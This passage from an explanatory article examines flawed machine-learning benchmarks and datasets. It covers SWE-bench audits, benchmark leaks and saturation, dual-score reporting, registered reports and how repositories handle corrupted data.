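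The argument also fits some problems with flawed datasets better than others. It can't explain why teams shuffle heartbeats between training and test sets, since a clean split takes no extra work. It fits rerunning old methods on a clean test better, because one team does all the work and all its rivals can use the results.

### A simulation of the market

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live test questions secret. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether secret tests would bring scores closer to what customers experience. Six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, and the simulation also includes four kinds of funder, a regulator and the media. Each developer's product has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and safety. Benchmarks and customers weight these abilities differently. Developers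 learn from their scores which abilities to invest in, and funders base their decisions partly on the same scores.

Switching from public to secret tests narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks when language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator. It widened the gap on the other three, which covered medical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. When simple rules made the decisions instead, the gap narrowed on nine.

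Dave and colleagues assume that a secret test weights abilities somewhat differently from the public one, so the gap can widen. Their medical benchmark puts 65% of its weight on knowledge. Suppose the other 35% is on reasoning, and a developer's product scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. Its public score is 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 = 60.5. If the secret test moves a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises to 63.5, but the product is no better for customers.

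When the secret tests had the same weights as the public ones, secrecy had no consistent effect. Secrecy could also keep questions out of the training data, but the simulation doesn't model this separately from the change in weights. The direction of the result also changed on four of the 13 benchmarks when Dave and colleagues considered only customers who care most about safety.

They present their results as hypotheses to test in real markets, which seems right. In the rule-based runs, the new weights alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, so the developers' reactions added little. Funders in the simulation also give more to developers with high scores by assumption, so it isn't evidence that real funders do.

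## What has led teams to switch

A team that switches to a clean test on its own has to rerun its rivals' methods and publish a lower score than the ones they reported on the old test. Others can encourage teams to switch by rerunning those methods for them, changing how scores are presented, closing the old test, or rewarding something besides the score. Researchers, companies and journals have tried most of these approaches, but few have measured the results.

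### Corrected data with scores already attached

Many teams in anomaly detection seem to have switched. After Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best detectors under point adjustment, researchers moved to other measures, which Lyu describes as the current reporting standard. In 2024, Liu and Paparrizos released TSB-AD, a dataset with corrected labels. They had already compared large neural networks with simpler methods under the stricter measures, so a team that adopts TSB-AD has scores to compare with from the start. In the tipping-point model, the share of teams that must move first falls from 60% to 50% when such baselines are available.

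Park and Kang say they chose TSB-AD because some older datasets label readings as anomalies that look just like normal ones, while in others each series has only one anomaly or always has it at the end. These are good scientific reasons. But their small network also had the best results on TSB-AD, so their example doesn't show that corrected data attracts teams whose scores would fall.

The main objection to replacing a test is that the new one may also have flaws. Under affiliation F1, one of the replacement measures, Lyu found that the best of just three random detectors came close to the best real detector on a quarter of the series. Lyu recommends reporting the score of a single run or stating the number of runs, and preferring measures based on precision and recall.

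Teams quickly adopted a correction to SWE-bench that raised scores. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a language model receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix the bug. The project's own tests then check the change, but some of those tests rejected correct fixes. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a subset of 500 problems. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI chose the 500 from these.

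Announcements of new models soon routinely included SWE-bench Verified scores. By contrast, most of the influential heartbeat papers did not use a free split that lowers scores, even two decades after its release. This is consistent with scores driving the choice of test, but a leading AI company also paid for the SWE-bench correction and publicised it, whereas the heartbeat split came from one research paper.

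### Two scores in one table

A team can also report its score on both tests. The table uses the invented numbers from the earlier example, in which a new method beats its rival on both.

| | Old test | Clean test | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's method | 93% | 78% | 15 points |
| New method | 94% | 81% | 13 points |

If the team publishes only its 81% on the clean test, readers will compare it with the rival's published 93% on the old one, and the new method will look 12 points worse. The table lets them compare both methods on the same test. The new method is ahead by one point on the old test and by three on the clean one.

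Only the 78%, the rival's score on the new test, requires the rival's code. A team that can't get the code can leave that cell empty and still prevent the unfair comparison, because the table shows both methods' scores on the old test. This takes one extra run of the team's own method, and a later team can fill in the missing score.

A team doesn't even need the extra run if the correction only removes faulty test cases, because it can drop those cases from its existing results and recalculate the average. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a coding benchmark score should also publish the results of any audit, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner subset if there is one. Developers can only calculate that second score if auditors say which cases are faulty. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the findings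 of its audits of two coding benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks, so other developers can't calculate it.

AI companies have so far preferred to add footnotes to their scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added the note "labs have noted evidence of memorization" to one coding score. Anthropic attached a similar warning to scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers learn from these footnotes that a score may be too high, but not by how much.

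Reporting both scores side by side doesn't stop authors from advertising the higher one. Three of the articles on fluid equations put the flattering comparison in the abstract and the fairer one later in the paper. A journal could deal with this by requiring both scores wherever either appears.

### Official splits and hidden tests

Teams can't choose their own split if someone enforces an official one. The 2004 heartbeat split lacked that enforcement because the AAMI recommendations don't specify how to divide the patients. A journal could require the split, or a dataset's host could release the data already divided and withhold the test labels.

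Mistakes in an official split are easier to correct than mistakes in private ones, although every team that uses the split inherits them. The 2004 split has recordings of one patient in both the training and test sets. A single new version would correct that for every team that uses it, whereas someone has to find the errors in private splits paper by paper.

Hidden tests go further, because teams can't train on questions they have never seen or choose a model by checking its answers themselves. People often say these tests also last longer, and Akhtar and colleagues examined this claim for language models.

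*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 if the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap becomes large compared with chance variation.

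Suppose the top model gets 90% of 400 questions right and the fifth gets 86%. The ordinary standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points, so R is 1.74 and the index is 0.05. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. With 20 in place of 400, the standard error is 10.3 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which they class as high saturation.

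By one study's measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the measure's use of the square root of the number of questions. When the researchers used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order from least to most saturated changed little.

A study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the benchmarks were private. One more saturated benchmark among those four would raise the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a substantial difference.

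Saturation is also a different problem from inflation. Scores on a hidden test may bunch near the top because the models have become good at the task, and those scores can still be accurate. Even if private tests saturate as fast as public ones, they may be better at preventing leaks.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though the age trend on its own was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly an effect of how the index is calculated, because the standard error shrinks as questions are added. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

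Akhtar and colleagues recommend regularly replacing some hidden questions and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) warns that designers may choose new questions because a current model fails on them, which would make the test unrepresentative of the task. Designers could avoid this by selecting questions by a fixed rule, such as using every problem published in a given month. To compare scores from different months, someone would need to run a few of the same models on each set.

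### OpenAI retires a benchmark, twice

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

OpenAI had audited the 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that couldn't guess or remember such details could score no higher than about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

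The leaks, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it produced details from the software's later release notes.

OpenAI published evidence against its own model, not just against its rivals' scores. It also had little to lose by dropping the test by then, because the top scores were close together and rising slowly. Developers dropped MMLU in similar circumstances. Neither case shows that a company will give up a test on which it has a large and growing lead.

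OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Others were already moving to it or soon did. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced that it would track the benchmark on its public dashboard and said that developers were shifting to it as scores on older tests neared the ceiling. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

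Anthropic was still using the old test, SWE-bench Verified, since its warning about memorised problems also covered it. The research group Epoch AI kept its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, online but added the label "Flawed". Earlier in February, Epoch AI had upgraded the software that runs the models, which raised scores significantly. It then retested key models and left the older results out of its default chart, which is a practical way to change a test without mixing old and new scores.

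The Center for AI Safety also did what a single team rarely can, running many companies' models in the same set-up.

| SWE-Bench Pro score | Reported by the developer | Same set-up for all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |

The order reversed. A common set-up isn't necessarily fair to every model, though, because GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when the testers ran it with OpenAI's own coding tool. Still, readers can see the set-up and decide whether it resembles how they would use the model.

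The day after OpenAI's announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks and begged readers not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. In one case, the benchmark's builders had copied tests from a version of a program that still contained the bug, so only a wrong answer could pass.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

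A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Passing these tasks is poor evidence of skill, because some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and in others the model may have guessed or memorized a detail that the description left out.

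OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, this time without naming a replacement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news item, quotes the suspicion that OpenAI was a sore loser, because xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken it on the benchmark. The timing is awkward, but OpenAI's word is not the only evidence for the finding. In addition to the February audit, a commenter on the LessWrong post checked the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

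This is the best available example of a major user getting other organisations to switch to a new test within months, and it also shows the risk of doing so. An audit of 100 tasks was enough to raise concerns, so OpenAI could have checked a sample before recommending the benchmark.

A company that gives up a public test may also turn to a private one. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks. Outsiders can't check whether such a test is free of leaks.

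### Rewarding something other than the score

Conferences can give people credit for building better tests. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has had a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks since 2021. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues welcome the track because researchers have long treated work on data as mere engineering. The track gives credit to teams that build clean datasets, but not to the first teams to use them. Koch and colleagues found that research on individual tasks was concentrating on fewer datasets even though there were plenty of new ones.

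A refutations track, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed for machine learning conferences in 2025, would reward critics in the same way. It could make flawed tests less attractive by raising the risk of a published correction for teams that use them. Critics might go after trivial errors or make mistakes themselves, but peer review and a published reply from the original authors would help, as they did in the exchange between Little, Varoquaux and Saeb.

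Registered reports change authors' incentives. Reviewers assess the question and method before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the team follows its plan. A team could register a subject-wise split and a list of baselines, and a low score would no longer put publication at risk. This is a stronger remedy than welcoming negative results. *PLOS ONE* welcomes them, and AUCs in its papers still cluster just above 0.8.

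The best evidence on the effect of registered reports comes from psychology. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which could explain some of the 52-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

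Machine learning teams often object that they can't plan a project in advance because they improve models by trial and error. They could experiment freely on the training data and register only the final test. A team could still run that test before registering it, unless another organisation holds the test labels.

Checklists require less of a team. TRIPOD+AI covers medical prediction studies, and REFORMS, which Kapoor and Narayanan published with 17 other researchers in 2024, covers any science that uses machine learning. REFORMS has 32 questions, including how researchers kept training and test data separate. Gevers and colleagues propose similar lists for people who build or use language benchmarks.

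It is unclear whether these checklists change which data teams use. The AAMI recommendations, an older standard that works in a similar way, are a discouraging precedent, because many heartbeat papers followed them and still put the same patients in both the training and test data. Teams can also complete a checklist as a formality. The July preprint on stroke prediction split its data properly but used a table whose patients may not exist.

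Questions that require evidence are harder to answer mechanically than yes-or-no questions. Authors can tick "Did you avoid leakage?" without checking, but someone has to count to answer "How many patients appear in both sets?" Authors would also have a reason to care if editors sent back papers that left the question unanswered, whereas a form attached to an already accepted paper gives them none.

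### What repositories can do

Publishing a correction beside a flawed dataset has not been enough to make researchers switch, even though websites that host datasets could reach every new user before a paper exists. The UCI repository, a long-established collection, has hosted a table of German bank customers since 1994. The table's documentation mixed up the meanings of eight variables. For example, it listed the code for renters as the code for homeowners. Ulrike Groemping traced the original sources and donated a corrected version in 2019, but Longjohn and colleagues report that researchers have still widely used the original.

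Fear of a lower score is an unlikely reason here. Correcting a category's name doesn't change the pattern a model can learn from it, so accuracy should stay about the same. Habit and ignorance are better explanations, and a prominent warning on the old page might overcome them.

Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to number each version of a dataset and explain what changed. Several versions of the Iris dataset, measurements of 150 flowers that students and researchers have used for decades, circulated with different values, so published scores on it are not strictly comparable. The creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, withdrew it over offensive content. Papers With Code then put a warning on its page for the dataset, stating that it "has been retracted and should not be used" and explaining why.

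Repositories could also refuse a dataset unless the uploader states who collected it, where and how. People can lie on a form, and some users of the Kaggle stroke table invented origins for it, but a named contact or an ethics approval number gives others something to check. Some hosts, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their role as storage and do not review data. A general repository can't employ experts in every subject, but it can require these details and show complaints next to the download button.

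Kaggle removed the stroke photographs after a dental journal complained about copyright, but Adrian Barnett's complaint about their scientific quality failed. This shows that a host is set up to handle copyright complaints. Barnett told Retraction Watch that he would use the copyright route again. That route can't work for most flawed datasets, because fabricated numbers or a bad split don't infringe copyright.

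Removal also leaves copies in circulation and can make published work harder to check. Kaggle's page for the photographs now shows only an error message that gives no reason for the removal, and the company did not answer a question about how it informs people who had used the data. Papers based on the images appeared as recently as this year. It would be better to block the download but keep a page that describes the dataset, explains the problem and lists known copies, and to give access to people investigating a paper. Barnett and his colleagues now plan to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to see how common such problems are.
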